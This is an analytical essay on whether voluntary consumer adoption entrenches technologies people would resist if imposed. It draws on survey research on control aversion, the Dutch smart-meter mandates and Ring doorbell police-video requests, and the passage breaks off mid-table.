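# Voluntary consumer adoption as a route to entrenchment of AI that would be resisted if imposed

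## The claim that people adopt what they would refuse if ordered to

People often adopt a technology because it is convenient, even though they would oppose it if a government, employer or landlord required it. Once enough people have it, the technology can be hard to refuse or remove. Critics of modern society have described similar patterns since the nineteenth century. The idea has recently entered the debate about artificial intelligence as one possible route to gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover, and humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

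A household buys a doorbell camera to see whether a parcel has arrived. The camera also records the sidewalk and passersby, and the clips go to a company's servers. Within a few years half the street has one, and the police can ask any of the owners for footage. If the police had instead ordered every household on the street to install the same camera at its own expense or pay a fine, most people would expect petitions, lawsuits and probably some vandalism. It is harder to say how strongly this example supports the claim, because nobody has issued such an order.

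*Voluntary adoption* is taking up a product by choice, with no legal or contractual duty to do so. *Imposition* is a requirement by a state, employer or landlord to use or accept a technology, with a penalty for refusal. *Resistance* includes refusing a technology, giving it up, protesting against it, suing over it and legislating against it. A technology is *entrenched* when removing or restricting it has become much harder than it was before adoption. *Exit cost* is what one person loses by ceasing to use a product. A technology can be entrenched even when its exit cost is low. Any owner can unscrew a doorbell camera in ten minutes and lose very little, but a city council that tried to ban the cameras after half the city had bought them would face opposition from the owners, the manufacturer and a police force used to the footage.

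Adoption and imposition are not always clearly distinct. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026), an essay on AI and privacy, points out that no law requires Americans to have a FICO credit score, but opting out means losing access to housing, credit and employment. A landlord who will not rent to people without a score is imposing it on them.

The claim itself has three parts:

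1. People resist a technology more when someone imposes it than when they are free to decline it.
2. People who have adopted a technology by choice resist it less later on, including when its uses widen or its terms get worse.
3. The end state can be close to the one that people would have refused.

Part 1 is the easiest to test, since researchers can present the same measure to people as an option and as an order and compare the answers. They call the drop in agreement caused by enforcement "control aversion." Testing part 2 requires observing the same people before and after they adopt. Comparing owners with non-owners isn't enough, because the people who bought the camera probably minded cameras less to begin with. Part 3 depends on what "close" means. A street full of private cameras may cover as much ground as a police network and still leave each owner free to refuse a request for footage.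 How much that freedom matters depends on how often owners use it and whether the police can get the clips another way.

Any of the three parts can be false while the others are true. For example, people might hate mandates but also rebel against a product they chose as soon as it works against their interests. Part 1 would then be true, but entrenchment would not follow.

### Two ways for resistance to fall

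If opposition does fade after adoption, users may have come to want the product. The owner of a doorbell camera, for example, may now like knowing who is at the door and feel exposed without it. Or users may dislike the product as much as ever but stay because leaving would be too expensive or difficult. Sales figures look the same in both cases. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking users in surveys whether they would leave if it were free and easy, or whether they would be glad to see the product disappear for everyone.

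If people stay because leaving is hard, legislators can make it easier, for instance by giving users the right to take their data elsewhere or by requiring companies to make their services work with their rivals'. That doesn't help people whose wants have changed, because they don't want to leave. Anything that would help them has to come before the habit forms, such as plain information at the point of sale, a trial period, or a public debate while most people have yet to adopt the technology. If their wants changed for good reasons, there may be nothing to remedy.

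### Where the idea comes from

The oldest text that writers on this theme usually cite is the 1840 volume of Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*. Tocqueville thought the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit the kind of oppression that democratic nations had to fear. He pictured a power above the citizens that would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", and that would look after their pleasures and manage their main concerns until they had little use for their own will. This power could coexist with the outward forms of freedom, and citizens would console themselves for being under guardianship by thinking that they had chosen their guardians.

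Tocqueville also argued that subjection in small matters happens every day without provoking resistance. It frustrates people until they stop exercising their will, which leaves them poorly equipped for the rare, large choice of who should govern them. This argument applies more to products like doorbells than to constitutions. But his guardian is an elected, centralized state that works through petty rules, and nobody buys anything from it. The consolation of having chosen does carry over to consumer products, but only loosely, because he thought an elected guardian was far better than an unaccountable one, and customers do not elect a company's management.

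Aldous Huxley applied the idea to what people want rather than to the rules they live under. In the foreword he added in 1946 to *Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932), he argued that government by clubs and firing squads is inefficient, and that a really efficient totalitarian state would rule people who need no coercion "because they love their servitude". He repeated the point in a 1949 letter to George Orwell, republished by the newsletter Letters of Note as *1984 v a brave new world*, saying that rulers would find suggestion more efficient than prisons. The foreword lists conditioning from infancy, drugs, a science for sorting people into their proper places and, in the long run, eugenics, all directed by governments that know what they want. This mechanism differs from the consumer technology that readers now often credit Huxley with predicting.

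The American political theorist Langdon Winner gave an account that involves no ruler. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he argued that people willingly sleepwalk through changes that remake the conditions of their lives, which he called "technological somnambulism". They judge a new device on narrow grounds, such as whether it meets a need, beats its predecessor or turns a profit, and learn its wider meaning later, as "side effects". He compared this to signing a series of social contracts and seeing the terms only afterward. He rejected technological determinism, the view that inventions drive social change and people can only watch, because it leaves no room for the real choices that arise along the way.

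Winner's best example was television. Few people who bought a set meant it to mind their children, and in the 1930s a forecast of seven hours' viewing a day would have met with laughter. When television supplies the conversation at work and at school, a household can't escape it by turning off its own set, so Winner granted only in a trivial sense that people can always turn off their TVs. This comes close to part 3, but people in the 1930s would have found the forecast absurd, which is different from refusing what it described.

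In *The Tyranny of Convenience*, a 2018 essay for the New York Times, the legal scholar Tim Wu identified the motive for such adoption as convenience, which he defined as easier and more efficient ways of doing personal tasks. He thought it strong enough to override what people take to be their real preferences. He preferred to brew his own coffee but hardly ever did, because instant was easier. "Convenience has the ability to make other options unthinkable", he wrote. Once people have used a washing machine, doing laundry by hand seems irrational even where it is cheaper, and a person who owns no cell phone looks like an eccentric or a fanatic. Many small choices add up. The easier Amazon is to use, the more powerful it grows, and the easier it becomes to use. Wu added that making things easier is not wicked and that it most helps those with the most drudgery in their lives.

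That essay is largely about changes in what people want. In a later interview with Columbia Magazine, *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, Wu put more emphasis on the effort of leaving. He said people can leave Amazon, but small frictions like typing in a card number or opening a new account keep them where they are.

An AI Frontiers essay makes nearly this claim about AI. It argues that most people would balk at a society in which AI systems score everyone's character, but that such a society could still develop gradually, starting with narrow uses such as a contractor letting an AI vouch for past projects.

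### If people chose it, is anything wrong?

An obvious objection is that consent separates buying a camera from being ordered to install one, just as it separates giving money away from being robbed of it. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch (2020) explains that consent matters because a life goes better when the person living it makes its main decisions, and being able to permit or forbid things is part of making them. He distinguishes two values that people conflate under the name of autonomy: living by one's own deep commitments and having the last word. An order to install a camera takes away the last word even from a householder who would have liked a camera anyway. On this view, part 1 of the claim describes people behaving sensibly, and the end state they reached by choice is different from the one they would have refused, even if the two look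 the same from outside.

Because of this retort, part 1 alone cannot count as a criticism of anyone. But Enoch does not think consent settles the matter. He faults John Stuart Mill for ruling out state action against Mormon polygamy simply because the women entered it voluntarily, without asking what had shaped their options and their will. Three replies to the retort raise similar questions.

One reply concerns people who never bought the product. A camera owner's consent does not cover the neighbor the camera films. Winner describes a man who liked to take long walks at night in San Diego, where everyone was expected to drive. The police repeatedly arrested him as a suspicious character, and the Supreme Court took his side. No law banned walking, but other people's cars had made it look odd. AI Frontiers predicts something similar for personal data, where the first people to share a flattering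 AI assessment will make everyone else's silence look bad. But this reply covers too much. Almost any popular purchase affects people who abstain, and not every such effect is a wrong. Some are welcome, as when a neighbor's camera deters burglars. The reply needs a line between harm and mere inconvenience, and with that line drawn, it supports rules about filming or arresting people but gives little reason to object to buying as such.

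The next reply is that buyers choose a bundle. Someone who buys a camera to see her parcels also gets the cloud storage, the terms of service and whatever the company adds next year, and she may accept the whole without agreeing to each part. Winner's contracts, whose terms become clear only later, are an example. Yet nearly everything for sale is a bundle, and a buyer can sensibly accept a part she dislikes for the sake of the rest. Nor are the terms always hidden on purpose, since television's makers did not foresee its use for babysitting. The reply is convincing where the seller could easily have split the bundle but did not, or where the objectionable part came after the sale. Even then, banning the bundle is an awkward remedy, because the buyer would also lose the view of her parcels. Enoch warns that taking away a person's best available option, while leaving in place whatever made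 it the best, adds insult to injury.

The most fundamental reply is that people's wants may themselves be shaped by what they can have. In his chapter *Sour grapes*, the political theorist Jon Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement if the wants come from a process that pre-empts the choice. His example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If we only count satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, and according to the preface to a later edition of Elster's book *Sour Grapes*, he would have done better with them. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. Someone who lives in a town where every porch has a camera, and who says she never cared much about privacy, may be in the same position as the fox.

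Adaptive preference is a narrower concept than its popularity suggests. For Elster, a preference is adaptive only if the person adjusts it unconsciously, in response to an option she believes is out of reach. He called deliberately training oneself to like what one can get "character planning" and did not condemn it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that being unconscious cannot be the whole fault, since hunger and sleepiness also arise unconsciously. He locates the fault in covert influence, meaning that the preference has an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. Enoch adds another condition. A teenager who lacks the talent to compose and settles on philosophy has an adaptive preference only if she now holds that she would choose philosophy even if she could compose. If she still ranks composing first, she has merely taken the best available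 option. By the same reasoning, a woman who stays in an oppressive community because of what she would lose by leaving is weighing losses, perhaps unjust ones, and her preference is not adaptive in any interesting sense.

Adaptive preferences are a kind of changed want, so the idea doesn't cover people who keep a product only because it is hard to leave. It also fits poorly with shopping, even when people's wants do change. In Elster's example, the fox stops wanting the grapes after he finds he can't have them. The first people to buy a video doorbell still had every alternative available, and they came to like it by using it. Elster's mechanism could only begin later, once the alternatives had gone. Enoch adds that adaptive preferences lack autonomy only where injustice helped to cause them, which is hard to show for a gadget. For most consumer products, the replies about non-users and bundles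 are more useful, because an outsider can check whether a neighbor is being filmed or whether the terms changed after the sale.

### Three rival explanations

Even when opposition faded and the product stayed, there may be a more mundane explanation. Each of the following could account for many examples.

People may keep a product they chose to adopt because they have learned that it is good. Someone who would have resented an order to buy a washing machine might buy one by choice and, a year later, refuse to part with it because she has found out how useful it is. If learning explains the change, opposition should also fall among people who were ordered to use a technology and then lived with it, and the users who know the product best should support it most strongly. If people think worse of a product the longer they use it but keep using it, that suggests they stay because leaving is difficult.

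The examples in this literature are also skewed toward products that lasted, such as the telephones and television Winner writes about and the washing machines and Amazon that Wu discusses. Writers rarely discuss products that people bought, disliked and stopped using, or warnings that proved wrong. An AI Frontiers essay concedes that online banking, health apps and social media put huge amounts of sensitive data online without bringing waves of disclosure in every area of life, though it expects AI to remove the frictions that prevented this. A fair estimate of how often adoption ends in entrenchment has to track products from launch and include those that buyers abandoned or legislators restricted.

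The last rival explanation, which the opening contrast left out, is that the optional version was a milder product. An owner can switch a doorbell camera off, point it at her own steps or throw it away, and a police order would hardly allow any of that. People can accept the mild device and refuse the harsh one without changing their minds. If the device stays mild, part 3 is false in that case. If it becomes harsher after the sale, its early mildness helps to explain how people ended up with something they would have refused. Separating the effect of the order from the effect of the design requires a device that has been both optional and compulsory, with little else changed. Smart electricity meters and Covid-19 contact-tracing apps come closer to that than most, since governments made them compulsory in some places and optional in others.

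## Smart meters and tracing apps, compulsory and optional

Smart electricity meters and contact-tracing apps allow a comparison between optional and compulsory versions of a technology, though neither is an AI system. In a German survey, a researcher asked the same people about both versions of a tracing app, but the compulsory version was hypothetical. The Dutch parliament considered real proposals for a compulsory smart meter, then an optional one, then a compulsory one again, but this took eighteen years, and the meter changed during that time.

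### The same app, recommended or required

For *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (2020), the economist Katrin Schmelz surveyed 4,799 adults in Germany online between April 29 and May 8, 2020. Stay-at-home orders were in force, and masks had been compulsory for only a few days. The country was still discussing a tracing app that would warn users who had been near an infected person.

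Her question described an app that would use phones' movement and contact data to send anonymous warnings of a possible infection, and that would work better with more users. Respondents then rated how far they agreed to use it themselves, from 0 ("not agree at all") to 4 ("fully agree"), both if the government strongly recommended the app but left it voluntary and if it were "compulsory and checked by the government".

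| Answer | If voluntary | If compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Fully agree (4) | 36% | 18% |
| Agree fully or mostly (3 or 4) | 51% | 29% |
| Do not agree at all (0) | 22% | 41% |

Forty percent of respondents were control-averse about the app, meaning they gave a lower answer for the compulsory version than for the voluntary one. Twelve percent gave a higher answer for the compulsory version, and about half gave the same answer for both.

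Schmelz asked whether people agreed, so someone who would resent the order but install the app to stay out of trouble should answer 0. She also compared the order with a voluntary version that came with a strong official recommendation, which a product sold in a shop doesn't have.

Average agreement with the tracing app, vaccination and limits on meeting people was lower when they were compulsory. One might expect compulsion to raise agreement with the app, because it has the same structure as experiments in which people can pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. In those experiments, many people contribute only as long as others do, and contributions fall when nobody punishes the freeloaders. Some respondents did agree more with masks and travel limits under compulsion, but average agreement with both was unchanged. For masks, 28 percent agreed more and about as many agreed less.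 Only 7 percent of respondents were control-averse about all five measures.

Few people, then, object to orders as such. Schmelz noticed that answers about the app and vaccination followed a different pattern from those about the other three measures, and suggested that this might be because enforcing them is more intrusive. A police officer can see from across the street whether someone is wearing a mask, but has to look into a person's phone to check for an app. This revives the rival explanation that the optional version is simply a milder product. A respondent who accepts the voluntary app and rejects the compulsory one may object to the inspection more than to the loss of choice. The survey cannot separate the two because the question put "compulsory" and "checked by the government" in the same phrase.

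People's survey answers may also differ from what they do. Germany released its voluntary app on June 16, 2020, and within six weeks people had installed it on 16.4 million phones, about 37 percent of those that could run it. Schmelz called this virtually identical to the 36 percent who had fully agreed to use a voluntary app. But the match depends on counting only the top answer as agreement; if a 3 also counts, the expected share rises to 51 percent. The survey also described an app that used movement data, while the released one relied on short-range Bluetooth signals. More importantly, Germany never ordered anyone to install the app, so the downloads can't confirm or refute the 18 percent figure for a compulsory app.

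### Why an order lowers agreement

Psychologists call this reaction *reactance*, an unpleasant arousal people feel when something threatens their freedom to act. Schmelz lists three ways that being ordered to do something might make a person less willing to do it.

Whether a government enforces a measure or leaves it voluntary may show people whether it trusts them to act responsibly. When the state of Saxony-Anhalt replaced its contact restrictions with recommendations, its prime minister said that the change was also a sign of trust in the population. In the survey, people who distrusted the government were more control-averse about all five measures. More surprisingly, so were people who thought that most others could be trusted. They may have felt that enforcement was an unnecessary insult.

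An order may also mean that someone who would have installed the app to protect others no longer has to treat the decision as a matter of conscience. And it takes away her say, the "last word" that Enoch thinks consent protects, even if she would have agreed.

These explanations do not apply equally well to consumer products. The first two depend on a government asking people to contribute to the common good. Most people who buy a doorbell camera want to protect their own parcels, so making the cameras compulsory would do little damage to public spirit. The explanation based on losing one's own say would still apply. The 18-point drop for the tracing app may therefore be a poor guide to how people would react to a compulsory doorbell camera. The drop could be smaller because there is less goodwill to lose, or larger because people have less reason to comply.

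### Vaccines, conformity and cars

Schmelz and the economist Samuel Bowles followed many of the same respondents through the pandemic. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2021) compares the answers of 2,653 people in spring 2020 with their answers that fall. The share who fully agreed to compulsory vaccination fell from 44 to 28 percent. Support for getting vaccinated voluntarily stayed at about two-thirds, so people had evidently turned against the compulsion rather than the vaccine. Daily infections had meanwhile risen fifteenfold, which should have made any effective measure more attractive, and average trust in public institutions remained high.

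Schmelz and Bowles then modeled how such attitudes spread. In their model, *f* is the share of the population already vaccinated, and *g(f)* is the share that prefers to be vaccinated after seeing *f*. Those who want the vaccine and haven't had it get it, which raises *f*, and the process repeats until *g(f) = f* and nobody new comes forward. The curve *g* slopes upward because people copy one another. It is higher when vaccination is voluntary, because orders put some people off. It is also steeper, because a neighbor's vaccination is much stronger evidence of confidence in the vaccine when the neighbor chose it.

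Straight lines are enough to see the effect. Suppose that *g(f)* = 0.30 + 0.65*f* if the vaccine is voluntary and 0.25 + 0.55*f* if it is compulsory. The two lines are only five percentage points apart at the start and fifteen at the end, the same gaps as in the model's published curves. But willing uptake stops at 86 percent on the first line and at 56 percent on the second, because each person who holds back also fails to persuade others. (A state can vaccinate the unwilling too, and the 56 percent leaves them out.)

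The difference in steepness is an assumption of the model, not a survey result. It is plausible, though, and it applies to shopping better than the arguments about public spirit do. A camera on a neighbor's porch works as a recommendation only if the neighbor was free not to buy it. If that is right, letting people choose removes an obstacle to adoption and also helps the product spread by example, an effect that compulsion would weaken.

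*Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles 2022) added a third round of the panel, from May 2021. Of the 2,018 people who answered all three rounds, only 3.3 percent opposed voluntary vaccination every time, while 16.5 percent opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three-quarters of the latter group had at some point been willing to take the vaccine by choice, so an early mandate might have turned passing doubts into settled opposition. By the summer of 2021, however, 73 percent of German adults had had at least one dose. Schmelz and Bowles estimated that a mandate would then have had little net effect on attitudes among the rest, because most of those who opposed the voluntary vaccine also opposed the compulsory one, and the undecided would have split about evenly. Control aversion makes willing people unwilling, so a mandate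 deters fewer people once the willing have acted, although Schmelz and Bowles warned that it might still sour people who would need further doses.

The 73 percent also served as a check on the survey, since it matched the share who had said in May that they agreed to voluntary vaccination or had already had both doses. This match counts answers of both 3 and 4, whereas the match for the app counted only 4, so the survey predicts behavior a little less closely than either match suggests on its own.

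*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports another survey, from April 2022, which asked 3,306 Germans about five changes to daily life: keeping cars out of city centers, eating less meat, heating the living room to no more than 21°C, giving up short-haul flights and avoiding carbon-heavy products. The average drop in agreement under compulsion was 52 percent larger than for the Covid measures. Forty-three percent fully agreed to the heating limit if it was voluntary, and 15 percent if the government enforced it. For all five changes, the best predictor of control aversion was the feeling that the rule "restricts my freedom".

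People who thought a measure worked were mostly less control-averse. Among those convinced that masks and travel limits were effective, compulsion even raised agreement. The authors note that the cause could run the other way, since a keen driver who hates the idea of a car ban has a reason to believe it would achieve nothing. For rules on meat and room temperature, believing in the policy did not reduce control aversion. Describing the rules as a shared moral duty or as a way to stop freeloading did not reduce it either. Resistance seems to be most stubborn to rules that affect the body or the home, where smart meters and doorbells are installed.

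### Getting used to orders

If people get used to whatever they live with, opposition to an imposed technology should also fade, and whether they chose it would matter less for entrenchment. Germany offers an unusual chance to test this, because some of its citizens grew up in East Germany, where the state compelled people to do far more.

Three decades after reunification, Schmelz found that people who grew up in East Germany were less control-averse than West Germans. The difference was greater among those who were at least twenty when the Berlin Wall fell. In that older group, East Germans were less control-averse about every measure except masks, by a modest 13 to 16 percent of a standard deviation or so. The exception fits the idea of habituation rather well, because East Germans had lived with surveillance, compulsory vaccination and travel restrictions, but masks were as new to them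 as to anyone else. For the tracing app, an East German background had the largest estimated effect of any factor, but the estimate was imprecise.

On this evidence, exposure may lower resistance even when nobody chose it, which would count against the idea that adoption has to be voluntary for opposition to fade. But control aversion is the difference between people's willingness to comply by choice and their willingness under a mandate, so it also shrinks when they are less willing to comply by choice. In the vaccination follow-up, people born in East Germany were more willing to accept a mandate but less willing to get vaccinated by choice. The regional difference may also predate the communist state, since, as Schmelz and Bowles note, landlords east of the Elbe ruled in an authoritarian way for centuries. The larger regional gap among older people favors the communist explanation, but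 age groups differ in other ways too.

The pandemic provides a more direct test, and it suggests the opposite. By April 2022, Germans had lived with Covid rules for two years, and the panel was about as control-averse as before. Schmelz and Bowles conclude that they have no evidence that exposure alone would make people mind climate mandates much less. People may adapt less to two years of rules that everybody expected to end than to forty years under a dictatorship. Both findings also concern attitudes to being ordered, and a person can still resent being ordered to use a device after growing fond of it.

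A mandate can entrench a technology even if people still dislike being compelled. Schmelz and Bowles give a model in which a city temporarily bans all but electric cars from its center. The ban annoys people and weakens their environmental motives, but it also leads some to buy electric cars. As the number of electric cars grows, charging stations multiply and prices fall. If enough people switch before the ban ends, electric cars become the cheaper choice and more drivers switch voluntarily. If the ban causes too much annoyance, too few people switch, and the share of electric cars falls once it ends. Compulsion can thus entrench a technology, as convenience can, but it risks a backlash that prevents this.

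### The Dutch meter, 2006 to 2011

Such a backlash stopped the first Dutch smart meter. A smart meter records energy use at short intervals and sends the readings to the grid operator, the company that runs the local network. The Dutch government began planning for smart meters in 2006, to make the retail energy market run more smoothly and to comply with a European directive that required meters to tell households how much energy they used. The legal scholars Cuijpers and Koops (2012) point out in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* that the directive did not oblige anyone to accept such a meter. The case for making the meters compulsory was that most studies found they paid off only if the vast majority of households had one. By 2011 the European Commission had also concluded that voluntary measures would not deliver all the available energy savings.

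The two bills the government put before parliament in 2008 required a smart meter in every household. Refusing one would be an economic offense, punishable by a fine of up to €17,000 or up to six months in prison. The meter would send the grid operator electricity readings every fifteen minutes and gas readings every hour. Energy suppliers would give customers detailed information to help them save. Grid operators could also cut off the supply remotely, for example when a customer did not pay.

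Readings this frequent show when people are home and roughly how many are there. From readings taken minutes or seconds apart, researchers could pick out the washing machine and the toaster, and sometimes tell which film was on television.

After the Dutch data protection authority objected, the minister agreed that suppliers could receive the fifteen-minute and hourly readings only if the customer consented. Daily readings remained compulsory. The lower house passed both bills in July 2008. The Dutch consumers' association was not satisfied and commissioned a study from Cuijpers and Koops, so they took part in the dispute they describe. They tested the bills against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home and permits interference only where it is "necessary in a democratic society". They concluded that the government had not shown that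 the detailed readings or the compulsion were necessary. A display inside the house might save as much energy without sending any data elsewhere.

The Dutch senate, which can reject bills but not amend them, refused on April 7, 2009, to accept the two smart meter bills unless the minister changed them. Senators objected to the detailed readings, but they were most alarmed that the meters were compulsory and that households could face prison for refusing one. The minister had promised to handle refusals "in a practical way" but had not ruled out prosecution.

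The amended scheme, which parliament completed in February 2011, removed the penalties and gave every household four options. It could keep its old meter, take a smart meter with remote reading switched off, take one with standard readings, or agree to more detailed readings. Under the standard arrangement, the grid operator read the meter about every two months, once a year for the annual bill, and when a customer moved or changed supplier. Cuijpers and Koops thought this a clear improvement, but they worried that if too few Dutch households accepted a smart meter, the government might start to press the rest. European law called for smart meters in 80 percent of homes if the benefits outweighed the costs.

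### Compulsory again, from 2026

Grid operators first installed the meters on a small scale. In a March 2014 letter to the Tweede Kamer (2014), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the minister reported the results of that phase and presented a draft decree for large-scale installation. The Raad van State (2014), which advises the government on legislation, noted that the decree dropped the requirement that every meter have a remote off-switch.

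By the beginning of 2026, about half a million homes still had an old meter with a spinning dial, according to Drimble's *Inspectie stuurt weigeraars van de digitale meter een dwangsom* (2026). The grid operators' latest order was for 7.9 million measuring modules, a rough guide to the total number of meters, so perhaps 6 percent were still of the old kind. Not all of the other 94 percent sent readings automatically, because some households had a plain digital meter and others had asked for remote reading to be switched off.

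Since January 1, 2026, every small electricity connection has had to have a digital or smart meter, according to the Raad van State (2025) papers on the new energy decree. Remote reading is still optional. In an answer to parliament, published in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van den Berg (JA21)* (2026), the minister explained that anyone who objects to it can have the smart meter's communication function switched off or choose a digital meter that has none. They then send in their own readings, as before.

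The grid operator first sends the household a letter offering a new meter. Replacement is free for those who make an appointment within six weeks, according to *Vervanging oude energiemeter* (2026), a page by RDI, the inspectorate that enforces replacement. The Rijksdienst voor Identiteitsgegevens' *Autorisatiebesluit Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastuctuur (Energiewet)* (2025) describes what happens if the household does not respond. The operator passes on the customer's details, and the authorities check them against the population register and write again. An inspector may visit, and the last resort is an order with a penalty for continued refusal. That penalty can reach €1,650, according to NL Times' *Dutch households refusing smart meters face fines up to €1,650* (2026).

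| | Bills of 2008 | Scheme of 2011 | Duty since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a household keep its old meter? | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | €17,000 or six months in prison | None | €1,650 |
| Automatic readings | Every 15 minutes for electricity, hourly for gas | About every two months, or none on request | None on request |

Many of the remaining refusers have a financial motive. An old dial meter runs backward when solar panels send power to the grid, so if a household draws 3,000 kilowatt-hours in a year and feeds in 2,500, the dial moves forward by only 500. For years this had little effect on the bill, because the Dutch net-metering scheme required suppliers to charge for the difference anyway. That scheme is about to end, and the 3,000 and the 2,500 will then have separate prices. A household whose meter records only the difference would still be charged for just the 500. *End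 of exercise for the reversing meter* (2026), by the solar company Zonnefabriek, gives this as the reason the dial meter has to be replaced. The grid operators' association, Netbeheer Nederland, also says the replacement is needed because a meter must be able to measure supply and feed-in separately.

It is unclear how many of the refusers own solar panels. Hart van Nederland's *Weigeraars digitale energiemeter riskeren dwangsom van 1.650 euro* (2026) reports that half a million households with panels refuse to switch, but Drimble gives that figure for all the old meters in the country, including those of people who had not yet had a letter. In any case, an owner who refuses in order to keep a favorable bill is not resisting surveillance, so the refusers of 2026 are not all continuing the privacy campaign of 2008.

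### Why the second mandate passed

Parliament refused to make smart meters compulsory in 2009 but has since done so. This may be the claimed pattern, in which a voluntary period wears down opposition, but at least two other explanations fit the available evidence as well or better.

One is that the 2026 duty is much milder. Nobody faces prison, the maximum penalty is about a tenth of the old fine, and a household can stop its meter from sending any readings. These changes address what senators had objected to most, so someone who opposed the first mandate could accept the second without changing her mind.

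The other is that few people were left to compel. In 2008 the duty would have fallen on every household in the country, but in 2026 it fell on about one in sixteen. The German vaccination panel suggests that a late mandate mostly reaches people who would have refused anyway and no longer puts off the willing. Voluntary adoption can therefore make compulsion easier without changing anyone's opinion, because it shrinks the group with a reason to fight. Cuijpers and Koops's worry about pressure on the last holdouts came true in this sense, though the government's reasons now had more to do with solar power than with a European target. Some opposition remained. In January 2026, after news that a Chinese company would supply many of the parts, a member of parliament asked how the government would make sure that citizens did not have to accept a meter whose risks nobody had openly assessed.

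The resistance of 2009 turned a meter that reported every fifteen minutes into one that most people could reasonably accept, and households can still opt out of remote reading. Opponents could achieve this because a mandate needs a law, and senators vote on a law at a known time and can reject it. There is usually no such vote when a company sells a product to willing customers and later changes what it does. People are more inclined to resist an imposed technology, and in a democracy they may also have better means of doing so.

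However, the meter is an imperfect stand-in for things people buy. Between 2011 and 2026 the grid operator offered it, and households that accepted mostly did so by letting the installer in. Few would have gone out to buy one. The Dutch case can show how consent by default made a later mandate easier, but it offers little evidence about products people actively want.

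## Smart doorbells and police requests for video

People buy doorbell cameras themselves, unlike smart meters. Ring, one of the most popular brands in the United States, makes a doorbell with a camera, microphone and speaker that lets owners see and hear visitors on their phones. Subscribers can also keep the recordings. Amazon bought Ring in 2018 for at least $1 billion. Police soon began to use the cameras' footage regularly as evidence. Ring ended its main arrangement for police video requests in 2024, revived it in a new form in 2025, and has since added features that owners did not buy the cameras for.

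### How the police became partners

Police forces helped to put up many of the early cameras. In *Amazon's Ring Around Neighborhoods Sets Off Privacy Concerns*, Forliti and O'Brien (2019) described how the police in Wolcott, Connecticut, a town of 16,000, raffled off free cameras. Arcadia, a suburb of Los Angeles, spent $50,000 on discounts for 1,000 cameras, and Ring matched such subsidies. Residents could still decline a camera, but taxpayers were covering part of the price.

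For a short time, police in Green Bay, Wisconsin, required anyone who received a free Ring camera from the city to hand over any video they asked for. The city got one camera for every 20 people who signed up for Ring's app through its link. The police dropped the rule after the Associated Press began looking into it. An official in Coon Rapids, Minnesota, where the police keep their own list of volunteers with cameras, said of any partnership that required sharing, "we would never do it". Green Bay's rule was mild, since it applied only to people who had accepted a free camera, but the police still abandoned it under press scrutiny, while requests that owners could decline spread across the country.

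Fortune (2019) reported that 405 police agencies were using Ring's portal by late August 2019. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, later counted more than 1,400, including 600 that had joined in the previous six months. In July 2022, Amazon (2022) reported 2,161 in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had been questioning the company about privacy.

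In the early system, an officer drew an area on a map and the portal emailed a request to every Ring user inside it, as EFF explained. In 2021, after mounting criticism, Ring made the requests public. They appeared as posts in Neighbors, its neighborhood-watch app, through a tool called Request for Assistance, according to the ABA Journal.

Amazon based its defense of this tool on a two-year audit by the Policing Project at New York University's law school, during which Ring made more than 100 changes to its products and policies. According to Amazon, the auditors found that the posts did not enable the "continuous, bulk, and directly accessible surveillance" that worried them most, and that most requests concerned fairly serious crimes such as burglaries, robberies and shootings.

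According to the same letter, Ring gave police video 11 times in the first half of 2022 under its emergency rule, which requires neither a warrant nor the owner's consent. An officer fills in a form, and Ring decides in good faith whether someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Ordinary legal demands were far more common, and they rose by 65 percent in 2021. More than 85 percent of those were search warrants, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But owners who had heard that sharing was always voluntary could now see that there was an exception and that Ring decided when it applied.

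On January 24, 2024, Ring announced that it would shut down Request for Assistance that week. It gave no reason, as PBS's *Ring will no longer allow police to request doorbell camera footage* (2024) noted. Police departments kept their accounts and could still post safety tips and updates in Neighbors.

### From an officer to an owner

The retreat lasted less than two years. In April 2025 Ring announced a partnership with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, and in September it launched the result, Community Requests, in the United States. Ring (2025) compared it to officers going door to door to ask for video, only faster and with a full record. Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests* sets out the procedure, which works like this:

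1. An officer at a local police or fire department writes the request. The department needs a verified Neighbors account and an account with Axon Evidence, Axon's database for digital evidence. The officer has to supply details of the incident, a date and time range, a map of the area, an investigation code and contact details.
2. Axon reviews the request, according to Ring's description in a report by WBUR (2025). It then appears publicly in Neighbors, and Ring users inside the area get a notification and an email.
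3. An owner can ignore it. The department doesn't learn who saw the request or who declined.
4. An owner who wants to help has 60 days to respond. She can search her own recordings by typing something like "blue sedan", and then picks the clips to send.
5. The clips go to Axon Evidence. Ring automatically gives the investigator her home address and the email address on her account, and she cannot take the clips back.

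An owner can therefore refuse any request, choose which clips to send, or turn the notices off. In one respect this protects her better than a knock on the door, because an officer who asks in person knows who refused. Posting a request also takes police only minutes, whereas knocking on fifty doors takes an afternoon, which discourages officers from doing it over a stolen bicycle.

Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, warns in its article *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now* that once owners share a clip with the police, they have no say over how long the police keep it or what the police do with it.

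Police with a warrant can get the video from Ring, so the owner can no longer refuse to share it. Under Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines*, what the company hands over depends on the kind of legal document it receives.

| Route | Can the owner refuse? | What the police receive | When the owner hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Request | Yes | Clips she selects, with her home and email addresses | Before she shares anything |
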